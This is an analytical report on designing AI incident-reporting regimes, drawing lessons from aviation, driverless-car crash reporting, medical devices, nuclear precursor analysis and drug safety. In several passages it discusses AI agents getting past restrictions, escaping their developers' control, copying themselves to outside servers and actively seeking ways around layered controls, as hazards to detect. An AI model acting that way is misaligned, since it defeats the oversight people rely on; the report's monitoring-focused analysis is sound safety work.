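Voluntary reporting can cover near misses and unusual events that nobody thought to define. It works best when the person reporting benefits personally, as pilots do from immunity. The railway programme shows how it can fail when companies have to opt in. The most serious gap is that companies have the strongest reason to withhold the most damaging information.

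The case for combining the two is strong. In their CSET proposal for a hybrid system, Dixon and Frase also suggest exploring automated data collection. When an AI agent gets past a restriction, software could flag it before any employee has decided whether the event matters. The best example of a combined system is how the FAA tracks collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. One study estimated that its systems captured 91% of them. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that other people had filed.

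Bird strikes are easy to recognise and seldom anyone's fault, so we shouldn't expect an AI reporting regime to capture 91% of incidents. Reporting channels can also interfere with one another. In medicine, staff became less willing to report mistakes internally when the law required a report further up the chain that named them. If AI companies have to forward every internal report with names attached, engineers may stop filing reports.

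| | Mandatory | Voluntary | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at capturing | Serious harm that the law defines clearly | Near misses and unfamiliar failures | Both, with several accounts of the same event |
| Most likely to miss | Events outside the definition, or that nobody noticed | Events that would badly damage the reporter | Events known only to people who fear every channel |
| Needs most | Audits and penalties | Trust and protection | Clear rules on what passes between channels |

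If AI stays a normal technology, incident reporting would rely mostly on voluntary and public channels. Mandatory reporting would matter more if AI became transformative.

### Staff, users and outside researchers

People outside management can report an incident that a company would otherwise hide, and the possibility that they might makes the company more likely to report it too. Suppose ten employees know about the incident in the invented example, and each has an independent 5% chance of telling the regulator. The chance that at least one does is 40%. This raises the overall chance of discovery from 30% to 58%, and lowers the penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile from $42m to just under $10m. In practice, employees' decisions aren't independent, because a company that frightens one of them into silence will probably frighten the rest.

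Whistleblowers need a different channel from engineers who want to share a lesson, because whistleblowers want the regulator to act. If one office handled both kinds of report, engineers would doubt its promises and whistleblowers would doubt its willingness to enforce the law.

Users see failures that developers never hear about, but they seldom tell the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. An AI incident reporting system that relies on a government website will miss most of what users know. It would be better to require companies to accept complaints, investigate the serious ones and pass them on. When one company sells a product built on another's model, the complaint also has to reach the model's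 developer, because the seller may be unable to fix the fault.

Someone also has to sort the complaints, most of which will be about poor service. But the person harmed may be the only witness to an incident. In a study of an emergency department, staff reported most of the incidents, and patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers identified others.

Outside researchers can find hazards before any user encounters them, and independent researchers helped reveal the 2026 break-ins. Testing a product's limits may breach its terms of use, so researchers also need a safe harbour, on condition that they act in good faith, avoid harming anyone and give the developer time to fix the problem. Users and outside researchers are little help with incidents involving a model the developer hasn't released, so for those the regulator depends on employees, automatic alerts and its own inspections.

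### If companies are racing

If AI stays a normal technology, AI companies will expect to sell products for decades. They will deal with the same regulators, insurers and customers every year, so a reputation for honesty helps them, and a fine still matters to them even if it comes two years late. Legal protection and clear definitions could be enough to get most incidents reported.

A race towards transformative AI would change the calculation. Suppose that reporting the incident in the invented example leads to a pause that shrinks the company's lead over a rival, a loss worth $500m, and that a concealed incident would be discovered only after the race is over. Reporting now costs $520.1m. With a 30% chance of discovery, the penalty for silence would have to exceed $1.7bn to make reporting the cheaper choice. Even with a 95% chance, it would have to exceed about $520m. The safe harbour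 that worked before would save the company only $15m, because it covers legal losses and most of the loss now comes from the reduced lead.

Fixed fines would be nearly useless in such a race. Fines that rise with revenue would be better, as would the power to stop a company from running a model whose incidents it had concealed. The regulator can also reduce the disadvantage of reporting by keeping technical details from competitors and not treating every report as a reason for a pause. If a pause is necessary, applying it to every company with a similar model would protect the reporting company's lead. A company frightened by what it has seen might even welcome such a pause, since its report could slow its rivals too.

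The chance of discovery could fall just as these incentives get worse. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI systems do more and more of the research while fewer and fewer people understand it, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers. Under those conditions, a reporting regime would need automatic alerts that go to the regulator and the company at the same time, and inspectors who can read the underlying logs, so that it does not depend on someone deciding to come forward.

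## Learning from harms that already occur

If AI remains a normal technology, a reporting regime is worthwhile mainly if it stops known failures from happening again. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes one such failure, in which a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. Before a report of that accident can prevent another, someone has to notice that robots have burst other cans, work out why, and find a remedy, such as storing pressurised cans elsewhere. Other warehouses then have to adopt the remedy, and injuries have to fall as a result. There is reasonable evidence for the early steps, but little evidence that injuries fall.

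### From a report to a fix

The AI Incident Database groups news articles and other submissions about the same event under one incident number. These numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. Two years earlier, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) was based on a little over 750 incidents.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 entries in November 2026. It is ten times larger partly because software picks its entries from the news and it includes "hazards", which have done no harm but plausibly could. One recent entry treats 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident. Another is a German official's forecast of job losses over the next 15 years.

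Editors at the AI Incident Database have traditionally matched new reports to incidents by hand. Russo and colleagues trained software to suggest the matches, using 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. Models that compare meaning did better than those that look for shared words, and full descriptions improved the rankings by 15 to 25 percentage points over titles alone. The software can help an editor recognize that two articles describe the same accident, but it can't identify which past accidents are relevant to a company's plans.

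Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, describe how the company Trustible tries to match AI incidents to companies that use AI for similar purposes. Trustible uses AI to summarise the purpose of the system in each incident, then compares the summaries with companies' descriptions of how they use AI. A firm with a coding assistant might learn that a different vendor's assistant had produced unlicensed code, which a search by product name would miss. But the method can only find incidents that the press or academics noticed, and Kornilova and colleagues don't measure whether companies that receive these matches have fewer incidents.

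Companies often know why a system failed when the press doesn't, but McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that they have not contributed as he hoped they would when he began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018. He blames the risk that a candid record of harm will help someone sue. He suggests that a company's lawyers turn its incidents into engineering requirements without increasing its liability. This could fix the company's own product, but its competitors would still have to discover the fault for themselves.

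Even a well-understood failure can keep recurring. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026. At least nine involve AI errors in court filings or rulings, mostly invented citations or quotations. The press has covered these embarrassing errors for years, and the remedy is to look up every case before citing it, so lawyers would learn almost nothing from another article about a sanctioned colleague.

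Sending warnings about a specific fault to the people who can correct it may work better. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues describe a US government pilot scheme that told more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their computer systems. It led them to correct over 3 million weaknesses, though some organisations would presumably have corrected theirs anyway.

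### Why a rising count can mislead

Booth (2026) reported in TIME that reports of AI-related incidents had risen by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to the AI Incident Database. The count may have risen because AI became more dangerous, but it also rises when more people use AI, when journalists take more interest in its failures, or when an editor adds incidents from old articles.

Atherton's list has 148 incidents, 37% more than the 108 in his or her roundup for November 2025 to January 2026. At least 15 came from Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated election videos there and searched back through the local press. This improved the historical record, but Atherton warns that it doesn't measure how often harm occurred in Kosovo or during those three months.

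Duplicate entries can also inflate incident counts. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. For 2024, eight entries were reduced to one.

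Driverless cars allow a more direct test, because California requires companies that test them to report collisions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and allowing for late press coverage barely improved it. Software that looks for turning points found five in the state's figures, and only two of them appeared in the database. The database also includes some crashes outside California and some involving supervised Teslas, but these are unlikely to explain such a poor match.

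### Harm per use

To tell whether a system is becoming safer, an analyst has to divide the harm by exposure, the number of opportunities for harm to occur. Suppose recorded incidents rise from 100 to 200 while use grows from 1 million to 3 million conversations. The rate then falls from 100 incidents per million conversations to about 67.

That answer assumes that the capture rate, the share of incidents that people report, is the same in both years. The table below uses a rate of 10% in the first year, so 100 recorded incidents represent 1,000 real ones, and varies the rate in the second year.

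| Capture rate in the second year | Real incidents in the second year | Change in real incidents per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,000 | Up by a third |
| 10% | 2,000 | Down by a third |
| 20% | 1,000 | Down by two thirds |

The same doubling in the records could therefore occur whether each conversation has become much more dangerous or much safer. A regulator also needs to know the total, because twice as many victims may need twice as much help even if each conversation has become safer.

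Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately, then using the two trends to label the problem. A problem is "escalating" if the rate of harm is rising and exposure isn't falling, and "mitigating" if exposure is growing but the rate of harm isn't. It is "concentrating" if a shrinking group of users faces the same or a greater rate of harm, and "receding" if neither trend is getting worse. When the data can't support any of these labels, they want the analyst to say so.

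Their main example is chatbots and self-harm. They estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the rate of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%. They label the problem "mitigating" with medium confidence, and calculate a 59% probability for that label, 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

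The method is more convincing than this result, because all of the estimated improvement comes from one company's figures. OpenAI had published how often successive ChatGPT models responded well in "challenging" conversations about self-harm, and Mengesha and colleagues applied those rates to every chatbot and every relevant conversation. Their totals are too high if ordinary conversations go better than challenging ones, and the true rate fell by less than they estimated if other companies' chatbots improved more slowly. A reporting rule could provide much of the missing data by requiring companies to submit usage figures along with their incidents.

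Usage figures are less helpful for deliberate attacks. Fraudsters don't disclose how many people they try to deceive, and targets seldom report failed attempts, so Mengesha and colleagues could not classify deepfake scams or cyberattacks.

Abraham and colleagues borrow a different idea from public health, where officials often have to act on incomplete case counts. They sort each type of harm into one of six phases:

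1. No recorded occurrence
2. Rare
3. Expanding rapidly, without effective controls
4. Endemic, without effective controls
5. Endemic, but under some control
6. Rare because controls work

Each phase suggests a different response, from watching for early cases to enforcing rules over many years. When software classified each month using only the AI Incident Database, the result matched its classification from California's collision reports in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. Abraham and colleagues therefore want panels of experts to decide which phase applies. When they read the database's reports themselves, they identified Cruise's arrival on California's roads in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as turning points. This was not a blind test, because they already had the official collision figures.

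Their other case study, on deepfakes, depended heavily on judgement. Recorded incidents surged in 2023, but after adjusting for press attention and the popularity of deepfake software, they date the lasting increase to March 2022. Their formal rules put the period since then in the fifth phase, but they chose the fourth because they knew of no outside intervention that had lastingly reduced the risk. They also point out that a regulator can order the owner of a driverless fleet to stop, whereas nobody can recall deepfake software that thousands of anonymous people have copied.

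### Crash reports from automated vehicles

Since 2021, NHTSA, the regulator in the Cruise case, has run the closest thing to a mandatory national AI incident regime. Its order covers certain crashes involving self-driving vehicles or vehicles with driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. IIHS (2026), an insurer-funded research institute, calls it the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind.

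NHTSA's analysts counted 1,493 separate crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an automated driving system was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) sorts them by type of crash and by what the vehicle was doing beforehand. Espeland (2026) analysed the same crashes and rightly makes no claim about safety.

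NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. A company with more crashes may therefore just have driven more miles. Some manufacturers also receive crash data from their cars almost immediately, while others hear about a crash only if the owner complains, so a company with better monitoring can appear more dangerous.

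Counts matter less when the aim is to find a particular defect. In 2024 NHTSA began investigating Waymo's driverless cars after a series of collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo corrected the software and in May 2025 formally recalled 1,212 vehicles. Similar crashes had revealed a pattern, and one company could send the remedy to its whole fleet. NHTSA had other sources besides its crash-reporting order, so this result can't be attributed to the order alone. Estimating how many collisions the new software prevented would again require knowing the number of miles driven.

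NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and only one company normally has to report each crash. Minor crashes involving self-driving vehicles need a report only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the self-driving vehicle hit the other one. The agency says in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that it often took several days to follow up on a report anyway, and that companies usually contacted it directly about noteworthy crashes. It also found that duplicate reports had little value and sometimes caused confusion.

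These are sensible reasons for changing the deadline. Consumer Reports (2025) wanted the order to continue, but objected to the narrower coverage and said the new version did little about underreporting. The new threshold also creates a break in the data, because reports could fall after June 2025 without any vehicle becoming safer. Monthly mileage from each company would have been a useful addition, and California already collects annual mileage from companies that test driverless cars.

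### What medical device reports don't describe

Manufacturers of AI medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). David Lyell and colleagues reviewed 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, filed between 2015 and October 2021. About 16% described actual harm, and another 66% described hazards that could have caused it. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. To prevent similar failures, hospitals should therefore check their scans and other inputs as well as the algorithm.

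Mistakes in using the device accounted for only 7% of the reported events, but they were about four times as likely as device faults to harm someone. A reporting regime that covered only technical malfunctions would miss some of the most important cases.

In 2025 Boris Babic and colleagues examined reports on roughly 950 AI devices and concluded that the FDA's reporting system was inadequate for assessing their safety. Its forms suit failures such as a pump stopping or a wire breaking. But an AI model can become less accurate without anything breaking, because a hospital's patients differ from those in the model's training data or because the relationship between symptoms and disease has changed. A doctor who sees one wrong diagnosis has little reason to suspect a trend. To find this kind of failure, a regulator would need periodic accuracy figures for different groups of patients, with the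 model's version and the date of its last update, and more incident reports on the existing form would not provide that information.

### Does reporting reduce harm?

The best evidence that a disclosure law can reduce ordinary harm comes from data breaches. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used US consumer complaints from 2002 to 2009 to compare identity theft before and after states began requiring companies to tell people about breaches. They estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Identity theft as a whole fell by less, since thieves also get personal data in other ways. Their estimate is broadly in line with the 10% fall in complaints that Wei and Heim cite for laws requiring reports to state attorneys general.

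Not all of the ways breach notification probably helps would carry over to AI. People who learn of a breach can freeze their credit or watch their bank accounts, and companies may spend more on security to avoid having to notify people of another breach. Neither response depends on a regulator finding a pattern. A confidential report about a hiring model would not alert the people it wrongly rejected, although the fear of having to file one might still make the developer more careful.

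Hospital reporting is a closer test of whether incident reports lead to learning, and the results are disappointing. Charitini Stavropoulou, Carole Doherty and Paul Tosey reviewed 43 studies in 2015 and found some evidence that hospitals changed procedures after incident reports, but little that patients' outcomes improved. In 2020 Jimmy Martin-Delgado and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of root cause analysis, in which staff trace an incident to its underlying causes. Only two showed that it had made patients safer, even to some extent.

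Reporting may work despite the weak evidence of improvement. A hospital that encourages reporting will record more incidents even if fewer occur, and it usually introduces other safety measures at the same time. But hospitals have had decades to produce a clearer result, and their failures are much easier to study than those of AI systems that change every few months.

The hypothetical regime described earlier costs $50m a year, and AI causes $2bn of repeat harm. With no catastrophe to prevent, the regime has to reduce that harm by 2.5% to pay for itself. A reduction as large as Romanosky and colleagues' 6.1% would save $122m. If AI reporting changes procedures without improving outcomes, as the hospital reviews suggest it might, the regime would lose the full $50m. A government that expects AI to stay normal should therefore spend part of the budget on getting fixes adopted, and test whether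 they work.

### Reports from deployers, users and open models

Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with mandatory reports from the main AI developers about a narrow set of severe events, plus voluntary reports from businesses and individuals who use the technology. They argue that developers understand their systems best, and that vague or broad duties produce too many poor reports. They would also send reports of AI failures through existing channels where possible, so the FDA, for example, would receive reports about a faulty diagnostic tool.

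That is a good starting point for failures a developer can see. But many of the harms in the AI Incident Database occur when a police force, law firm or employer uses a system, and the developer may not know about them. The FDA already requires hospitals and similar facilities, as well as manufacturers, to report certain device problems. An AI regime could also require reports from large organisations that use AI in decisions about health, work or public benefits, and let small businesses and individuals report voluntarily.

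Open models widen the gap, since their developers may never learn of incidents on other people's computers. Matias and Zhang therefore argue that reporting should extend to the other organisations that supply or use the system. They also want the rules to take into account how independently an AI agent acts, which tools it can use and where it operates. By early 2026 people had downloaded huge numbers of agent tools, about half of them designed to work in unconstrained environments. A law based only on the computing power used in training can't distinguish an agent that drafts emails from one that makes payments.

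Individual reports will still be poorly suited to some harms. Mengesha and colleagues suggest surveys for harms that are already widespread, such as sexual deepfakes, and company data for private ones, such as conversations about suicide. When an open model used in hospitals is faulty, the most useful report may come from a hospital that names the exact version it runs. The developer can't withdraw every copy, but a regulator could warn other hospitals using that version.

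## Reading reports for early warning of catastrophe

A reporting regime can prevent repeat failures and still give no warning of a catastrophe. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, urged the British government to collect reports partly as early warnings of larger harms, and doubted that existing regulators would capture the new kinds of harm that frontier AI might cause. An early warning works only if the catastrophe shares causes with smaller events, someone reports one of those events, and someone else recognises what the report means in time to act.

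### Do small accidents predict large ones?

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that preventing the less serious accidents would reduce major injuries in proportion.

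That follows only if accidents at every level have the same causes. A refinery might record 300 slips for every explosion, but putting non-slip paint on the stairs won't prevent explosions. Heinrich's figures are also impossible to check, because later researchers could not find the original records.

The evidence on whether minor and serious accidents share causes is mixed. Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen found in 1998 that rates of fatal and non-fatal accidents in Finnish construction had moved in opposite directions between 1977 and 1991. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang reported in 2000 that passengers on US airlines with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a lower risk of being killed. Both results could be partly due to careful organisations recording more of their minor accidents. But in a 2004 study of British railways, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf found that only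 3 of 21 types of cause differed significantly in how often they contributed to near misses, damage and injuries.

It makes sense to build a separate triangle for each hazard. A regulator that wants to know whether AI agents are getting better at escaping their controls might learn a great deal from near misses in which agents got past one control and were stopped at the next. It can learn nothing about this from a fall in the number of lawyers citing invented cases.

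### Good injury figures at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into a vent stack that opened straight to the air, and the vapour caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation found that the refinery's injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history and about a third of the industry average. Managers had relied on this rate as a measure of safety, but it mostly reflected falls, cuts and similar accidents, which have little to do with whether a tower overflows. The board also counted eight earlier releases of flammable vapour from the same type of stack at the refinery between 1994 and 2004, which were more relevant warnings.

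In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for counting this second kind of event. Its most serious tiers cover leaks, the next covers occasions when a process exceeded its safe limits or set off a safety device, and the lowest covers lapses in routine such as overdue inspections. An AI developer could similarly count how often agents try to get past a restriction, how often they succeed, and how often the next control stops them. It would count complaints about a chatbot's answers separately, just as falls on the stairs should be counted separately from leaks.

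### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

Even a report of the right event can fail to prevent a disaster. On 24 September 1977, a false signal cut off part of the water supply at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. A pressure relief valve opened and closed nine times, then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. The operators misread their instruments, thought the system had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes and closed off the leak. The reactor had been running at low power, and its core was undamaged.

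Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania plant from the same manufacturer. Its operators also cut back the emergency water, but they took more than two hours to stop the leak, and about half the core melted.

The owner of Davis-Besse had reported the 1977 event to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Engineers at the manufacturer had also understood the danger and written memos asking that operators get clearer instructions. Those instructions did not reach Three Mile Island in time, so reporting the precursor did not prevent the accident there.

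### How nuclear regulators score a precursor

In 1978 a review group advised the NRC to analyse precursors systematically, and the agency set up a programme to do so after Three Mile Island. The programme estimates how likely the core was to suffer damage, given what had already gone wrong.

Suppose, to simplify, that a reactor loses outside power and has two backup generators, each of which fails 2% of the time. If the core is damaged only when both fail, and the failures are independent, the event scores 0.02 × 0.02, or 4 in 10,000. If one generator was already broken that day, the same power cut scores 2 in 100, which is 50 times as high. If a generator is broken but no power cut happens, analysts calculate how much the broken generator raised the probability of core damage over the period it was out of action.

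An event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how staff screen and score events. A contractor reads every event report from the plants and discards the roughly 85% that meet none of a list of criteria, such as the failure of a safety system. One criterion is deliberately open and lets reviewers keep any event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. Analysts then adjust a computer model of the particular plant to match what happened. They also search up to a year of the plant's other reports for faults that overlapped in time, because two faults that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

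In 2024 the plants filed 165 reports. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows that reviewers discarded 141, analysed 24 and found nine precursors. Through an inspection, they found a tenth that the plant had not reported. Over the ten years to 2024 there were 74 precursors, and two of them carried about 65% of the total risk. Counting the precursors without scoring their risk would have hidden this almost completely.

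Scoring might not have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, though. The NRC's list of significant precursors, which analysts compiled with hindsight, has 15 entries for 1977 and 1978. The September event at Davis-Besse scores one in a thousand, tied for the lowest of the 15, while an event in California in March 1978 scores 300 times higher. A regulator who started with the highest scores would have reached Davis-Besse last or nearly last. A score estimates how close one plant came to disaster on one day, but it doesn't measure how many other operators would make the same mistake.

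### What an AI version would lack

Nuclear analysts agree that they are trying to prevent core damage, and they know most of the ways it can happen. They also have decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail. AI has no single equivalent of core damage, since an engineered pandemic and an AI system that escapes its developer's control would come about quite differently. Nobody has a tested model of how either would happen. Wei and Heim add that new capabilities can appear unexpectedly after a system's release and lead to unanticipated types of incident.

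A rougher method is to count the controls that remained when an event stopped. An agent that was one control failure away from getting loose deserves more attention than one that three other controls would have caught. But multiplying the controls' failure rates can greatly understate the risk. Suppose each of three controls stops 90% of attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. If an agent capable enough to beat the first control has a 60% chance of beating each of the others, 3.6% of attempts succeed, which is 36 times as many. Diesel generators can also share a common fault, but an agent may actively look for a way around the next control.

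An AI regulator should therefore sort events into a few broad levels and publish its reasons, without claiming that a particular break-in had a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a catastrophe. It could borrow the method of searching for overlapping faults almost unchanged. For example, a monitoring failure and an agent's unauthorised internet access in the same month might each look minor when reported separately.

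### Thalidomide and Vioxx

Drug safety shows that a danger stands out among reports when the injury it causes is unusual. A German company began selling thalidomide in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe limb malformations that were otherwise extremely rare. In 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia, independently connected these malformations with the drug. By then it had harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. Even with such a distinctive injury, thalidomide stayed on sale in Germany for about four years.

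The painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, but these are common among the older people who took it, so a doctor whose 70-year-old patient had one had no particular reason to blame the drug. Its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after five years on the market, because a trial with about 2,600 patients found roughly twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among those taking Vioxx as among those taking a placebo. David Graham of the US drug regulator and colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

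Drug regulators often look for signals by comparing proportions:

**reporting ratio = share of this drug's reports that mention the injury ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it**

Suppose 2% of reports about one drug mention limb malformations, compared with 0.02% for all other drugs. That ratio of 100 would be hard to miss. For a second drug, 6% of reports mention heart attacks, compared with 4% for all other drugs. That ratio is 1.5, so one widely used rule, which requires a ratio of at least 2, would not flag the second drug even though it might injure far more people than the first.

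AI reports could support the same comparison, which doesn't require usage figures. If a new model's reports mention ignored restrictions five times as often as other models' reports do, someone should find out why. An agent copying itself to a stranger's server would be an even clearer signal, as thalidomide's injuries were.

A dangerous trend could also resemble the Vioxx case. If a coding assistant raised the share of programs with a serious security hole from 10% to 12%, no individual would think of reporting it, because programmers have always made such mistakes. Waiting for incident reports would therefore be the wrong way to find the increase, even if everyone were honest. A controlled comparison could find it, but would need about 3,800 programs written with the assistant and 3,800 without it to have an 80% chance of doing so at the usual level of statistical significance.

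### The chance that anyone hears about a precursor

Suppose a catastrophe has ten precursors, each with the same independent chance of a report. The probability that the regulator receives at least one is:

**1 − (1 − capture rate)¹⁰**

At a capture rate of 6%, the typical figure for drug reactions, this is 46%. At 50%, close to the rate for US hospitals' own systems in the more recent study, it is over 99.9%. So having several chances to notice a danger can make up for quite poor reporting.

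A single report may not reveal a pattern, however. If an analyst needs three similar reports before taking the danger seriously, the probability of getting them is 2% at the lower capture rate and 95% at the higher one.

It is also optimistic to assume that reports are independent, because companies have similar reasons not to report and all ten precursors may come from one company. The next table keeps the average capture rate the same and changes only how reporting varies between companies.

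| How companies report | Chance of at least one report, average capture 6% | Chance of at least one report, average capture 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Each precursor has an independent chance | 46% | Over 99.9% |
| All ten come from one company; half of companies report rarely and half more often (0% or 12%; 10% or 90%) | 36% | 83% |
| All ten come from one company that reports everything or nothing | 6% | 50% |

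In the last case, extra precursors don't help. A second source independent of the company, such as an outside tester or the victim of a break-in, would help more than another reminder to its staff. Most of the precursors that matter under the transformative forecast could well come from two or three frontier developers, which makes the bottom rows of the table more realistic than the top one.

### How much AI changes while a report is on its way

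METR measures AI progress by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. If that continues, task length grows by a factor of 2^(d/3.6) over a delay of d months.

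| Delay | Where such a delay occurs | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Reporting deadline in New York and Illinois | 2% |
| 15 days | Reporting deadline in California | 10% |
| 3 months | Interval between developers' summaries of risk from internal use | 78% |
| 170 days | Average lag for driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database | Nearly threefold |
| 1 year | A typical annual report | Tenfold |
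| 18 months | From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island | 32-fold |

Abraham and colleagues measured a 170-day gap between events and the news reports about them, so a database built from press reports is far too slow to give early warning of a catastrophe.

By comparison, whether companies must report within 72 hours or 15 days seems to matter little for most events, though it does matter for an attack still under way. Months are more likely to be lost before a company detects an event or while an analyst tries to understand it. An annual review of trends would describe models that could handle tasks only a tenth as long as current models can.

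These figures measure the length of software tasks, and danger doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR data on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every alternative assumption tested, though the exact task lengths were much less certain. Changing the 3.6-month doubling time by 10% in either direction gives growth of between eightfold and thirteenfold a year, which doesn't alter the practical conclusion.

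Progress is also less impressive where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This affects the kind of warning to expect, because the ability to break into computers has a clear test of success and so may improve faster than abilities that depend on judgement.

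### Why people read near misses as successes

A regulator can receive a report of a near miss in time to act on it and still find it reassuring. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, studied events in which only chance had prevented a failure. In one experiment, people assessed a manager who had cut corners on a spacecraft mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but some people read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that a serious problem arose but luck saved the craft. The third group judged the manager much as the first group did.

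Another experiment, by Dillon and Tinsley, asked people whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or stop and wait. Everyone saw the same data on how often such storms caused failures, but one group also read about near misses, in which the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. The danger felt smaller to that group, and they were more willing to drive on.

NASA made a similar mistake with the space shuttle. Insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank on most flights for which there were pictures, and each safe landing made the problem look more like routine maintenance. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged *Columbia*'s wing, and the shuttle broke apart during re-entry, killing all seven people on board.

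Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied hazards such as hurricanes and found that people's response to a near miss depends on how it is described. People can see the same event as proof that the system coped or as proof that it almost failed. Sandman (2014) summarises the results in *Interpreting Near Misses*, a column for industrial safety specialists. When the description stresses that the system coped, people take substantially fewer precautions. When it stresses how close the system came to failing, they take about as many precautions as people who heard nothing about the near miss. A regulator that publishes alarming stories should not assume that they will make people more cautious.

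Sandman also points out that it can be rational to find near misses reassuring. Safety specialists usually know roughly how many near misses occur for each accident, so for them more near misses mean more danger. Most people don't know this ratio, so each harmless near miss is evidence that accidents are relatively rare. Someone who starts out considering every possible accident probability equally likely should put the chance of an accident next time at 1 in 12 after ten harmless near misses, and at about 1 in 102 after 100.

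AI incidents belong in the second category, since nobody knows the ratio. People who expect AI to stay a normal technology can therefore reasonably treat a hundred contained failures as evidence that controls work, though this assumes that the next event will be like the previous hundred. If the newest models can complete tasks ten times as long as those in last year's near misses, much of that evidence is out of date. An analyst should give more weight to incidents involving recent models, and should check whether each near miss ended because a control worked, because the agent lacked some skill or because it happened to stop. Only near misses that ended because a control worked offer reassurance that might hold for newer models.

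### Catastrophes without precursors

Incident reports can't warn of a catastrophe that has no earlier incidents. A new model might be far more capable than its predecessor, or someone's first attempt to use it for a biological attack might succeed. Investigators nearly always find precursors to industrial disasters, but this is weaker evidence against the worry than it seems because, as Sandman says, they look for precursors after the accident and nobody catalogues the similar events that led nowhere. The NRC's 74 precursors in ten years, none of which ended in a damaged core, show that precursors often don't lead to disaster.

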